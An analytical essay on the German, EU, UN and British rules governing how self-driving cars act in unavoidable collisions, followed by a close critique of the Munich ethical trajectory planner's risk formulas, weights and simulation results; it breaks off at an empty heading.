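Criminal courts judge a driver's evasive action afterwards, but Germany and the European Union also set rules that a manufacturer must satisfy before its cars may drive without a human. A few of these rules cover unavoidable collisions, which lawyers and philosophers call dilemmas if every available manoeuvre threatens somebody. The rules put people ahead of property and forbid a car to favour its own occupants. They do not settle whether a car may compare how many people each manoeuvre would endanger, or how it should weigh a likely injury against an unlikely one.

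### The Ethics Commission of 2017

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The commission published its rules in 2017. Rule 2 makes reducing harm the aim, and rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property when a hazard is unavoidable.

Under rule 8, genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the specific situation, so nobody can program an answer that is ethically beyond question. The commission reasoned from criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. That judgment is made in retrospect and is hard to turn into a general instruction for a machine.

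Rule 9 and its explanation matter most for evasive action:

- A car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

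The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries conflict, and the commission's members could not agree on how to reconcile them. One argument followed a Constitutional Court judgment on hijacked airliners, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others degrades them to mere instruments. The other was that nobody knows, when a car is programmed, who its victims will be, so a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people it later injures.

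The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but it thought that minimising harm might be permissible where several people are already in imminent danger. If a car is sliding towards three pedestrians and can steer so that it hits only one of them, this exception could apply because all three were already in danger. But if the car can spare all three only by mounting the pavement and hitting a fourth person, it sacrifices someone uninvolved.

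### Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act

In July 2021 the Act on Autonomous Driving added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. It applies to vehicles that can drive themselves within a defined operating area without a human driver. Paragraph 2, number 2 requires an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

(a) It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.

(b) If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it considers the importance of those interests and gives human life the highest priority.

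(c) If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it does not weight people by personal characteristics.

Clause (a) does not specify a unit of measurement. A planner that minimises the sum of everyone's injuries and one that minimises the worst injury to any one person both seem to satisfy it, though they can select different paths.

Clause (b) ranks legal interests, which are the things the law protects, such as life, health and property. Life comes first, and the others rank by their "importance", which presumably puts a broken leg above a broken headlight. This ranking doesn't resolve cases where the same interest is at stake on both sides, as with two pedestrians.

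Clause (c) covers choices in which every option endangers people. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) reproduces the German wording, which uses *Schädigung* (harm) in clause (b) but *Gefährdung* (endangerment) in clause (c). Some English translations use "harm" for both. The difference matters because a car in an emergency can only estimate the probability of harm. Clause (c) applies while the outcome is still uncertain, so a car may not accept a higher chance of hitting a man because he is old.

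The act does not define "personal characteristics". Kriebitz and colleagues ask whether obeying traffic law is one. If it is, a car could not be programmed to hit a jaywalker rather than someone crossing legally. They doubt that obeying traffic law is comparable to age or ethnicity, but the act can be read either way.

The legislature left out two parts of rule 9, the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people. A decree of June 2022 partly restored the protection of uninvolved people, in response to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other road users or uninvolved third parties, the decree forbids it to put the occupants' protection ahead of those people's.

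The act also restricts the remote supervisor that every such vehicle must have. According to Kriebitz and colleagues, it requires measures to counteract a manoeuvre by the supervisor that would endanger other people in traffic. A German robotaxi in the same situation as Sherman Watson's Waymo would therefore probably have to reject a command to creep towards the man holding its bumper. The provision protects pedestrians from a supervisor's mistakes, but it has no evident exception for attackers.

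### The matching EU provisions

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for type approval, the certification of a vehicle model before sale. It covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. Several provisions in its Annex II resemble the German ones.

Point 1.1.2(d) requires the system to adapt to safety risks and give the highest priority to protecting human life. It is one of the rules for ordinary traffic, so it affects how a car passes a cyclist as well as how it behaves in a crash.

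For emergencies, point 2.1.1 requires the system to detect the risk of a collision and respond appropriately, by braking or evasive steering, to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to "minimise risks to safety of the vehicle occupants and other road users". Unlike clause (a) of the German act, this point refers to risk directly. It covers both occupants and other road users but does not specify how to combine the risks to each group.

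Point 2.1.1.1 repeats the German ban on weighting by personal characteristics. Point 2.1.1.2 provides that protecting human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protecting human life inside it. The German decree applies this rule only when endangering others is the only way to escape danger, while the EU version has no such condition.

The EU wording prohibits giving occupants' lives more weight than the lives of people outside the car, but it allows giving them equal weight, or giving a pedestrian's life three times as much. It also mentions only life, so any ban on breaking a pedestrian's leg to spare a passenger a bruise would have to come from the general duty to minimise risks.

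Under point 2.1.2, the avoidance strategy "should" take the vulnerability of road users into account, a weaker requirement than the "shall" used elsewhere. A cyclist is more vulnerable than a driver because she has no vehicle body around her. An eighty-year-old is also more vulnerable than a twenty-year-old, but taking age into account is in tension with the ban on using personal characteristics. The two provisions are compatible if a planner may consider a person's means of travel but not their age, even where age would improve its estimate of the injury.

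The European Commission defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. Overall risk can fall even when the risk to other road users rises. In a hypothetical example, human-driven taxis seriously injure ten occupants and ten other road users over some distance, while automated taxis injure two occupants and fourteen other road users over the same distance, so the total falls from twenty to sixteen. Point 2.1.1.2 is an argument against approving such a fleet, but it was written for single emergencies, and the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk.

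### Applying the texts to three collisions

If a car cannot stop in time and will hit either an empty parked car or a pedestrian, both the German act and the EU regulation require it to steer into the parked car, however expensive that car is, provided that doing so does not seriously endanger anyone else.

The answer is less clear when the danger to the pedestrian is remote. Braking might leave a one-in-100,000 chance of killing her, while swerving would certainly wreck the parked car. Giving human life absolute priority would require the car to swerve, but a car that accepted any material loss to eliminate even the smallest risk could hardly drive at all. Property must therefore count once the probability of death is low enough, but neither text gives a threshold.

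The law does not settle what should happen when one pedestrian is on the first path and two are on the second. The duties to reduce harm and minimise risks favour sparing the two. The commission's ban on offsetting and the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the German constitution weigh against this. Most German legal scholars read Article 1 as forbidding anyone to sacrifice fewer people to save more. Kriebitz and colleagues find it plausible that the act follows this Kantian view, but they think developers need a clear statement. The EU regulation also applies in countries whose constitutions have no equivalent of Article 1, so its sentence about minimising risks could mean something different in Austria.

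The path with fewer people on it can carry the greater risk. Suppose the first path has a 0.9 chance of hitting the single pedestrian, and the second a 0.3 chance of hitting both of the others, with equal injuries in each case. The expected number of people hit is 0.9 on the first path and 0.6 on the second. Neither text excludes a program that always spares the larger group, which would take the first path, or one that minimises risk, which would take the second.

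In the third case, an occupant's safety conflicts with a bystander's. One example is the hypothetical bend with the stationary lorry, where the car could brake, swerve partly or swerve fully towards a pedestrian on the verge.

A manufacturer that gave both people's risk equal weight would program the full swerve, and could argue that it had not subordinated the pedestrian to the occupant. One that gave the pedestrian's risk double weight because she is vulnerable would program the partial swerve. A third could follow the commission's rule about uninvolved people and program the car to brake. All three could plausibly claim to comply with the EU regulation, which clearly excludes only a program that gives the pedestrian's risk less weight than the occupant's. The law therefore does not set a ratio between averted and imposed risk.

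### Kirchmair's case for regulating dilemmas

Lando Kirchmair, a legal scholar, considers this silence the act's main defect. He accepts that no answer to a dilemma is comfortable, but argues that if the legislature doesn't decide how cars behave in one, manufacturers will. He thinks private companies have no authority to make those decisions about other people's lives. He also expects them to avoid the subject because it doesn't help sell cars.

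His legal argument rests on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to take precautions against threats to life as well as to refrain from killing, so every option needs a justification. A state that forbids cars from diverting towards a smaller group lets the larger group die, while a state that requires them to divert shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. Choosing at random would lead to more deaths overall than always sparing the larger group, and leaving the decision to companies would only change who makes it.

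Kirchmair concludes that Article 2 neither prohibits nor prescribes protecting the larger group, though the duty to protect life may favour it. He distinguishes road accidents from the hijacked airliner because shooting down the aircraft almost certainly kills its passengers, while a swerve only changes people's chances of survival. He cites *Finogenov*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian forces' use of gas to end the Moscow theatre siege did not violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. He concedes that the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered, whereas a swerve may endanger a bystander to save someone else.

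The second difference is that road users form a community exposed to similar dangers. People who did not know whether they would be in the larger or the smaller group would want cars to spare the larger one. This argument works well when the choice is between one pedestrian and two, since anyone who walks could be in either group.

This argument is much weaker for the occupant and the bystander. On the hypothetical bend, the partial swerve cut the occupant's risk from 0.16 to 0.07 and gave the pedestrian a risk of 0.02. Someone equally likely to be in either position benefits, because their average risk falls from 0.08 to 0.045. Someone who never rides in such cars gets only the added risk, so the program fails the commission's condition that it reduce everyone's risk equally.

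Kriebitz and colleagues had identified much the same gap a year after the act passed. They see the act as a proof of concept for a limited number of vehicles, and expect lawmakers to amend it as the technology spreads. Until then, they think ethical conventions and companies' own measures are still needed alongside the law. But they do not want to leave everything to companies, and they agree with Kirchmair that the public sector should decide whether a car may consider the number of people it might hit.

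Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo set out a fuller position in their 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. They argue that a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, with human rights as a tie-breaker when these give no clear answer. For example, utilitarians might favour the young, Kantians would refuse to, and surveys are divided, so they rely on the right to equality to reject the use of age. Their resulting rules include reducing risk, saving the greatest number, obeying traffic law and limiting active interference.

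Their evidence that the public wants cars to save the greatest number may be weaker than they think. They report that 81.6 per cent of respondents in one survey still chose to save more lives when equal treatment was also an option. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, checked the survey's supplementary material and found the figures apparently reversed, with 81.6 per cent choosing equal treatment. If he is right, the survey supports something closer to the German ban on offsetting.

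### Hölzer's technical objection

Hölzer is a doctoral researcher in Hamburg who also works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, but he writes in a personal capacity. His review of the book uses an imaginary engineer to ask whether a car could carry out the choices that lawyers and philosophers discuss, and he thinks it mostly could not.

A driving system cannot reliably recognise age, gender or social status. It also cannot always tell how many people are in front of it, because one pedestrian may hide another. The consequences of a swerve are harder still to predict, because other road users react to it, some outside the sensors' view. If the car leaves the road, it may also lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Hölzer therefore argues that describing such a situation as a decision about whom to kill assumes knowledge the car doesn't have.

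In the example of the invented bend, the partial swerve averted a risk of 0.09. If the car can estimate the imposed risk only as somewhere between 0.005 and 0.08, the ratio of averted to imposed risk could be anything from 18 to about 1.1, and the engineer cannot tell whether the manoeuvre passes a three-to-one test.

Hölzer concludes that braking must be the default until engineers can manage these uncertainties. He considers evasive action legitimate only if the system can reliably estimate the risk it adds and determine that this risk is acceptable. He finds the same requirement in the German act, because a car cannot aim to reduce harm with a manoeuvre if it cannot predict what harm the manoeuvre would cause. He also finds it in a UN regulation on lane-keeping systems that sets strict conditions for emergency steering.

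He is persuasive about the default but less so about the dilemma, because always braking also determines who bears the risk. The uncertainty also varies. A car may be unable to tell two pedestrians from three but easily able to tell one from a crowd at a bus stop. A manufacturer also could not comply with the EU regulation by fitting a brake-only system if steering into an empty lane would clearly have avoided a foreseeable collision.

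Hölzer's account of unequal treatment exposes another weakness in the law, which is that a car can put some groups at greater risk even if no line of code weights anyone by a personal characteristic. Cameras and other sensors detect children less easily because they are smaller, and a system trained on data with few wheelchair users may recognise them late. To correct this, engineers have to label people by category and test the system's performance for each group. Clause (c) and its EU counterpart should therefore let developers use such characteristics to find out whom the car overlooks, even though they bar the car from using them to choose a victim.

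### The position in late 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU rules in March 2026 but left the provisions on unavoidable harm unchanged. Its additions concern cars that park themselves, which must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path in the direction of driving. This absolute duty is feasible because such cars may not exceed 30 km/h. Ignoring reaction time, a car that decelerates at 8 m/s² stops from that speed in about 4.3 metres, compared with 48 metres from 100 km/h. The protection is limited, however, because the car's safety distances are based on a "smallest relevant object" specified by the manufacturer, meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to.

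The United Nations has prepared general rules for automated driving systems. Its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on vehicle standards, voted for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The vote did not bring the rules into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

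The first instrument is a regulation, provisionally numbered 185, under a 1958 treaty through which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. The draft becomes binding unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The second is a global technical regulation under a 1998 treaty. Each country, including the United States, decides whether to adopt it into its own law.

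Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the January draft of the technical regulation, which requires that an automated vehicle's driving not cause a collision and that the system aim to reduce the severity of any unavoidable collision. The first requirement discourages swerving into a bystander, because the car would then cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The second gives no rule for choosing between victims. Sidley also notes that the draft has no quantitative performance requirements.

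Both UN drafts rely instead on the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces a session report in which the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts depend more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A regulator could look in the safety case for an explanation of how the manufacturer weighs a pedestrian against a passenger, but the manufacturer might not have included one.

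Britain has also set a general safety standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State to issue a statement of safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make British roads safer overall. The Act has no equivalent of the German clauses on dilemmas or the EU rule about people outside the vehicle. The comparison with a careful driver gives pedestrians some protection, since such a driver would not normally mount a pavement to avoid a dented wing. The requirement to make roads safer overall is a weaker safeguard, because a fleet could meet it while shifting some risk from passengers to pedestrians, unless the principles rule that out.

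## The Munich planner that distributes risk among road users

German and EU law require manufacturers to reduce harm but don't specify how to weigh one person's risk against another's. Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) wrote a planner that weighs these risks with explicit formulas. They released a preprint in 2022, published the paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 and put the code online as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, so other researchers can rerun the simulations. TUM's announcement (2023) called the planner the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making an either/or choice. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), added a survey, more simulations and a clearer version of the main formula.

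### From candidate paths to a choice

The planner works through four steps and starts again a tenth of a second later.

1. It generates candidate trajectories, which are paths with a speed at every point. To do this it varies the car's sideways position and its speed at the end of a two-second horizon, then combines the variations. For every trajectory, it estimates the risk to each road user it has detected.
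2. It sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. From the bottom up, these hold trajectories that are physically impossible, that lead to a predicted collision, that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and that pass every check.
3. It computes a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that isn't empty.
4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost, and the car starts to follow it.

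Two seconds is a short horizon, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres. Geisslinger found that longer horizons used more computing time without much benefit. A one-second horizon, however, was too short to assess an overtaking manoeuvre, so the car could get into danger the planner had not predicted.

The planner calculates the probability of a collision from a neural network's predictions of where each road user will go. For every tenth of a second, the network gives a bell-shaped probability distribution centered on the road user's most likely position. The planner adds up the probability that falls within the space the car would occupy, then multiplies it by the estimated harm. The highest value along the trajectory is that road user's risk.

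### Estimating the harm of a collision

The harm estimate starts with how abruptly a crash would change each party's speed. For a collision between A and B, A's change in speed is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the collision angle. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. A logistic curve, which climbs from near 0 to near 1, then converts the change in speed into harm:

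H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for vehicle occupants and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that is hit. In the raw data, a crash into the driver's side looked worse than the same crash into the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The researchers corrected for this by treating the two sides alike.

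The curve gives the probability that a crash causes a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. A risk of 0.1 is therefore roughly a one-in-ten chance that someone is seriously hurt. This is easier to interpret than an abstract harm score, but it puts a badly broken thigh and a death in the same class. The planner can respond to the higher speeds that make death more likely, but it has no separate figure for death.

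### Four principles in one sum

The risk cost of a trajectory combines four principles. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of risks the planner is comparing.

- The Bayes principle minimises total risk. Its cost is the average: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n.
- The equality principle reduces differences between people. Its cost, J_E, is the average of |R_i − R_j| over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
- The maximin principle looks after whoever could fare worst. Its cost is J_M = (H_max)^γ, where H_max is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is, and the exponent γ is at least 1.
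- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger. Its cost is J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + r_nR_n, where each *r* runs from 0 to just below 1.

The preprint's formula for the total contains an apparent misprint. It adds the Bayes cost and then subtracts the same cost again, which would remove it altogether. The surrounding text describes subtracting the responsibility cost, and Geisslinger's thesis gives the formula as

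J_Risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − (w_B / n) · J_R

where each *w* is a weight that somebody has to choose. The division by *n* is important. J_B is an average and J_R is a sum, so without the division the discount for a person could exceed the cost of endangering them, and the car would gain by increasing the danger to someone who had broken a rule. With the division, the planner simply counts (1 − r) of that person's risk in the average.

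Geisslinger defends the mixture by showing what each principle would do alone. Total risk would favour a 50 per cent chance of the worst injury for one person over a 50 per cent chance of an injury of severity 0.6 for each of two people. Equality would favour certain worst injuries for two people over a 10 per cent chance of a slight injury to one of them, because the first option puts both at equal risk. Maximin would favour certain injuries of severity 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50 per cent chance of the worst injury for both people.

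### Two trajectories and three people

Suppose an oncoming van drifts across the centre line towards a self-driving car with one occupant. The car can brake in its lane or swerve towards a cyclist on the right. Each cell gives probability times harm, using invented figures.

| Person | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Car's occupant | 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| Van driver | 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
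| Cyclist | 0 | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 |

(The real planner lists the car's risk from each possible collision separately. One figure per person keeps the arithmetic short.) With all weights set to 1 and nobody held responsible, the costs are:

| Cost | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Average difference | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Worst harm, γ = 1 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Total, γ = 1 | 0.633 | 0.927 |
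| Worst harm, γ = 12 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| Total, γ = 12 | 0.233 | 0.195 |

The planner brakes when the exponent γ is 1 but swerves at the cyclist when it is 12. Geisslinger describes γ as a technical adjustment that brings the worst-harm term to about the same size as the others. An exponent of 12 would be plausible for that purpose, because the average risk to the car in his simulations was about 3.4 in 100,000, and shrinking a harm of 0.5 to that size would take an exponent of roughly 15. A regulator who inspected only the weights would therefore miss a seemingly technical setting that can determine whether the planner endangers the cyclist.

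If the planner assigned the van driver a responsibility of 0.5 for crossing the line, the average for braking would fall to 0.083 and the average for swerving to 0.057. The narrower gap would make braking more attractive, but with γ at 12 the car would still swerve.

### The planner as a proportionality rule

In this example, swerving averts a risk of 0.24 for the two drivers and imposes a risk of 0.12 on the cyclist, a ratio of two. The planner never calculates that ratio. Its formulas use each person's risk on each trajectory but not who was in danger to begin with, so the cyclist gets no extra protection for being a bystander.

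The same thing happens on the hypothetical bend with the stationary lorry. The average risks are 0.08 for braking, 0.045 for the partial swerve and 0.035 for the full swerve. The differences between the occupant's risk and the pedestrian's are 0.16, 0.05 and 0.05, so the equality term ranks the two swerves equally and both ahead of braking. Unless the worst-harm term changes the result, the planner takes the full swerve, which a three-to-one ratio would have forbidden.

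The responsibility term could supply the missing ratio. Geisslinger and colleagues propose giving motorised road users a small *r* however they behave, because their mass and speed bring danger into traffic. If total risk were the only principle and a car occupant's *r* were 2/3, the planner would count only a third of the occupant's risk, so a swerve would have to avert three times as much risk to the occupant as it imposed on a pedestrian. The researchers presumably have a much smaller value in mind, and an *r* of 0.1 would require a ratio of only about 1.1.

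The maximum acceptable risk no longer applies when no trajectory satisfies it, so it is a weaker safeguard than it appears. In the van example, both braking and swerving would exceed a cap of 0.05, so the planner could still choose either, and the cyclist could end up with a risk of 0.12.

The order of the validity levels also decides between some trajectories before the planner weighs any risk. Taken literally, it ranks a trajectory with a predicted gentle bump against another vehicle below one that avoids every predicted collision but passes dangerously close to a cyclist. The bump might be the better choice, but the planner would reject it without comparing the two trajectories' risks.

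Averaging causes a different problem, because it dilutes one person's risk as the number of people grows. A risk of 0.1 to one pedestrian adds 0.05 to the average when the planner compares two people, but 0.002 when it compares fifty. If the others have no risk, the pedestrian's contribution to the equality term falls from 0.1 to 0.004. Geisslinger and colleagues normalise the terms on purpose, so that the size of the risk cost doesn't depend on how many people are around. But the costs of travel time and comfort don't shrink as the number of people grows. If slowing down added 0.01 to the travel-time cost, the planner would slow down to spare the pedestrian when there were two people in the scene, but not when there were fifty. In ordinary driving, a low cap would normally exclude a risk as large as 0.1, but the same dilution affects every risk below the cap.

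In an emergency the planner ignores travel time, but people who are in no danger can still change its choice. If 47 people whom neither manoeuvre endangers are added to the van example, the average and the difference shrink to 0.006 and 0.012 for braking, and to 0.004 and 0.007 for swerving. The worst-harm term does not shrink. With γ at 12, the total is now 0.018 for braking and 0.079 for swerving, so the car brakes, whereas without those 47 people it swerved. The new choice may be better for the cyclist, but people whom neither manoeuvre endangers shouldn't affect it. These are inferences from the formulas, not results from the simulations. An engineer could avoid the problem by using sums instead of averages or by leaving out anyone whose risk is the same on every trajectory.

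### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic situations from Europe, the United States and China. Some come from recordings of real traffic, and others are artificial and designed to be hazardous. The scenarios are so hard that the winners of two phases of a 2023 competition solved only 36 and 50 per cent of those they were given. The accident figures therefore don't show how often such a car would crash on real roads.

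The researchers compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk in its cost function. They focused on the 100 highest risks in each group because most of the rest were close to zero. The ethical planner produced risks for the car similar to those of the selfish planner, and much lower risks for other people, especially vulnerable road users. The results for harm in simulated accidents were less clear. In the preprint, which weighted all the principles equally, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to third parties. The researchers attributed the discrepancy between the risk and harm results to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

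The thesis used different weights and reported the accident harm in full, along with results for planners that followed a single principle. The figures are sums of harm, measured on the 0-to-1 scale, over all 2,000 scenarios.

| Planner | The car | All other road users | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
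| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner nearly halved the total. Switching from the selfish to the ethical planner lowered the total by only about 2 per cent, but it cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. Other motorists seem to have borne more of the shifted harm than the automated car did, although Geisslinger describes the shift as one from vulnerable people to the car. Harm to the car rose by 0.51, while harm to third parties who were not vulnerable rose by 1.07, from 3.16 to 4.23. Those motorists gained nothing from the automated car's journey, although their own vehicles gave them some protection. With so few accidents,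 a handful of crashes could change these numbers.

The principle of avoiding the worst harm did badly at protecting vulnerable people, who usually stand to suffer most in a collision. They suffered more than three times as much harm under it as under the planner that minimised total risk. A planner that disregards probability will accept many likely crashes to avoid an unlikely one that would be slightly worse. It seems hard to justify giving this principle a large weight.

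*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making*, a companion paper from 2023, reports that lowering the cap can reduce risk in the 2,000 scenarios. In the thesis, adding a cap to the ethical planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 14.13 at one in a thousand and to 12.00 at one in 100,000, but harm rose again to 12.73 at one in a million. Geisslinger attributes this rise to the simulated traffic, which never reacts, so a cautious car that slows down or stops can be hit by vehicles that real drivers would have braked or steered away.

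A cap is easier to defend in ordinary traffic. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car without a cap overtakes a slow scooter despite oncoming lorries, because the lost time eventually outweighs the danger. With a cap of one in ten million, the car stays behind the scooter.

The fixed behaviour of the other road users limits the whole evaluation. A swerve in real traffic makes people brake, freeze or swerve themselves, but the simulated road users do not react. The researchers also could not test the responsibility principle, since road users who never react cannot sensibly share responsibility for avoiding a crash. The collision probabilities covered uncertainty about where other people would go, but not errors in detecting people or in locating or controlling the car. Those errors are much of what worries Hölzer when he argues for braking by default.

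### Choosing the weights by survey

The preprint leaves the choice of weights to society. For the thesis, Geisslinger tried to find them with an online survey of nine questions. Each question described two options and gave the probability and harm for two people under each. The questions didn't mention cars or say which of the two people the respondent might be. Geisslinger used the answers to work out how much weight each respondent gave to total risk, equality and the worst harm.

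Geisslinger kept the 247 of 273 participants who had spent at least two seconds on every question. On average they gave 53.5 per cent of the weight to total risk, 34.7 per cent to the worst harm and 11.7 per cent to equality, and the ethical planner in the table uses these weights. The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of respondents, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers, so combining them describes this group's judgments fairly well. But about four in five respondents were men, most were German and many were in their twenties, and individual answers varied widely. Geisslinger calls the averages a compromise rather than a consensus.

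Krügel and Uhl found a preference for keeping a car further from vehicles with more people in them. No choice of weights in the Munich planner can capture this, because the planner assigns one risk to each road user. It therefore treats a full minibus the same as a van of equal mass carrying only its driver.

The survey also had no questions about responsibility or bystanders. Someone who accepts slightly raising one person's risk to prevent a large increase in another's might object if the first person had been standing safely on a pavement. Geisslinger proposes a future question in which respondents choose how much of the risk to move onto the automated car when a pedestrian crosses on a red light. A similar question about a bystander would provide the ratio missing from both the law and the planner.

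### The pedestrian who is running for his life

The planner is supposed to assign responsibility by computing a reachable set for each road user, which is the area that person can physically and legally reach in the next few moments. Under the traffic rules, a person isn't responsible for a possible collision inside their set, but can be responsible for one outside it if they would have had to break a rule to be there. The researchers also assign responsibility according to a road user's options, so a driver who runs into the car in front is responsible for the crash. They leave the values of *r*, and how it should vary with the seriousness of a violation, for future work.

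The planner's designers raise the hard case of a pedestrian who runs into the road because someone is chasing him. Suppose that braking in the lane gives him a risk of 0.12 and the car's occupant none, while swerving into a wall gives the occupant a risk of 0.10 and the pedestrian none. A planner that minimised only average risk would swerve, unless it discounted the pedestrian's risk by more than a sixth because he had broken a traffic rule. If the equality term has the same weight as average risk, the discount must exceed a half before the car stays in its lane, because the discount applies only to the average and the equality term still counts his risk in full.

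The discount is the same whether the man on foot is fleeing a killer or looking at his phone. A driver who broke traffic law to escape a serious threat could plead duress of circumstances in an English court, but the planner has no equivalent for a pedestrian. The pursuer may also be out of the sensors' view. Geisslinger gives a similar example in which a driver swerves to avoid a third car that the automated one can't detect. The planner might assign responsibility to that driver for a reasonable reaction.

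Geisslinger and colleagues accept that errors like this will occur but don't think they should stop anyone from trying. They also defend the term as a way to discourage people from stepping out in front of cars that always stop, as people have done to robotaxis. But a discount in the weights affects only the rare cases where the car must choose between people, and few pranksters would know about it. It would do little to deter them, and it would give less protection to the fleeing pedestrian, the small child and the man who misread a signal. German and European bans on weighting people by personal characteristics may not prevent this, since it is unclear whether obeying traffic law is such a characteristic. The discount for mass and speed is much safer to use, because the car can detect that someone is driving a lorry without having to know why.

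### Objections to combining principles

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) commented on the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* summarises an objection, apparently theirs, that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles directly oppose one another in certain scenarios.

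Maximin, the principle of giving priority to the worst-off, may be out of place in a car's planner. John Rawls defended it for a society's basic institutions, which shape people's whole lives. It does not follow that a car should apply it to the next two seconds. The person who could be hurt most in a collision may be a rich cyclist, who is "worst-off" only in having less physical protection.

Geisslinger's thesis can be read as answering the objection that the principles conflict. He treats their disagreements as the reason to combine them, since each can correct the others' worst results. In some simulated scenarios, the trajectories selected under two different principles were more than 15 metres apart after two seconds. A weighted sum always produces an answer in such cases, but its quality depends on the weights, and the van example shows how easily changing one setting reverses the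 answer. The conflicts would be less troubling if the planner applied some principles as limits, even in an emergency, before weighing the rest.

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) bases a car's decisions on people's moral claims instead of on costs. Under its Ethical Valence Theory, everyone near the car has a claim on how it behaves, and the strength of that claim depends partly on how badly the person could be hurt. The car satisfies as many claims as it can, in proportion to their strength. When claims conflict in an unavoidable collision, it acts on the strongest.

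This can lead to different choices from those of the Munich planner. If the strength of a claim depended only on possible injury, the cyclist in the van example would have the strongest claim, with a harm of 0.8, and the car would brake. The lower total risk of swerving would not count against this, because Evans and colleagues exclude appeals to how good or bad an outcome is overall, apart from its effects on particular people. This protects a bystander on a bicycle, but it could also make the car accept a large danger to several occupants to avoid a slight chance of hitting her, unless the strength of a claim took probability into account.

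The theory also allows partiality, which Geisslinger deliberately excludes. Evans and colleagues think a passenger may reasonably see the car as acting on her behalf and expect it to favour her and her family to some degree. They treat being a passenger as one factor among several and warn against letting it decide everything. The EU's rule about people outside the vehicle would forbid a setting that put passengers' lives first. Evans and colleagues describe their work as a "what if" study and don't recommend particular settings. They leave designers to select a moral profile and regulators to judge it, so the theory doesn't supply a ratio either.

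### Later planners and the step to real roads

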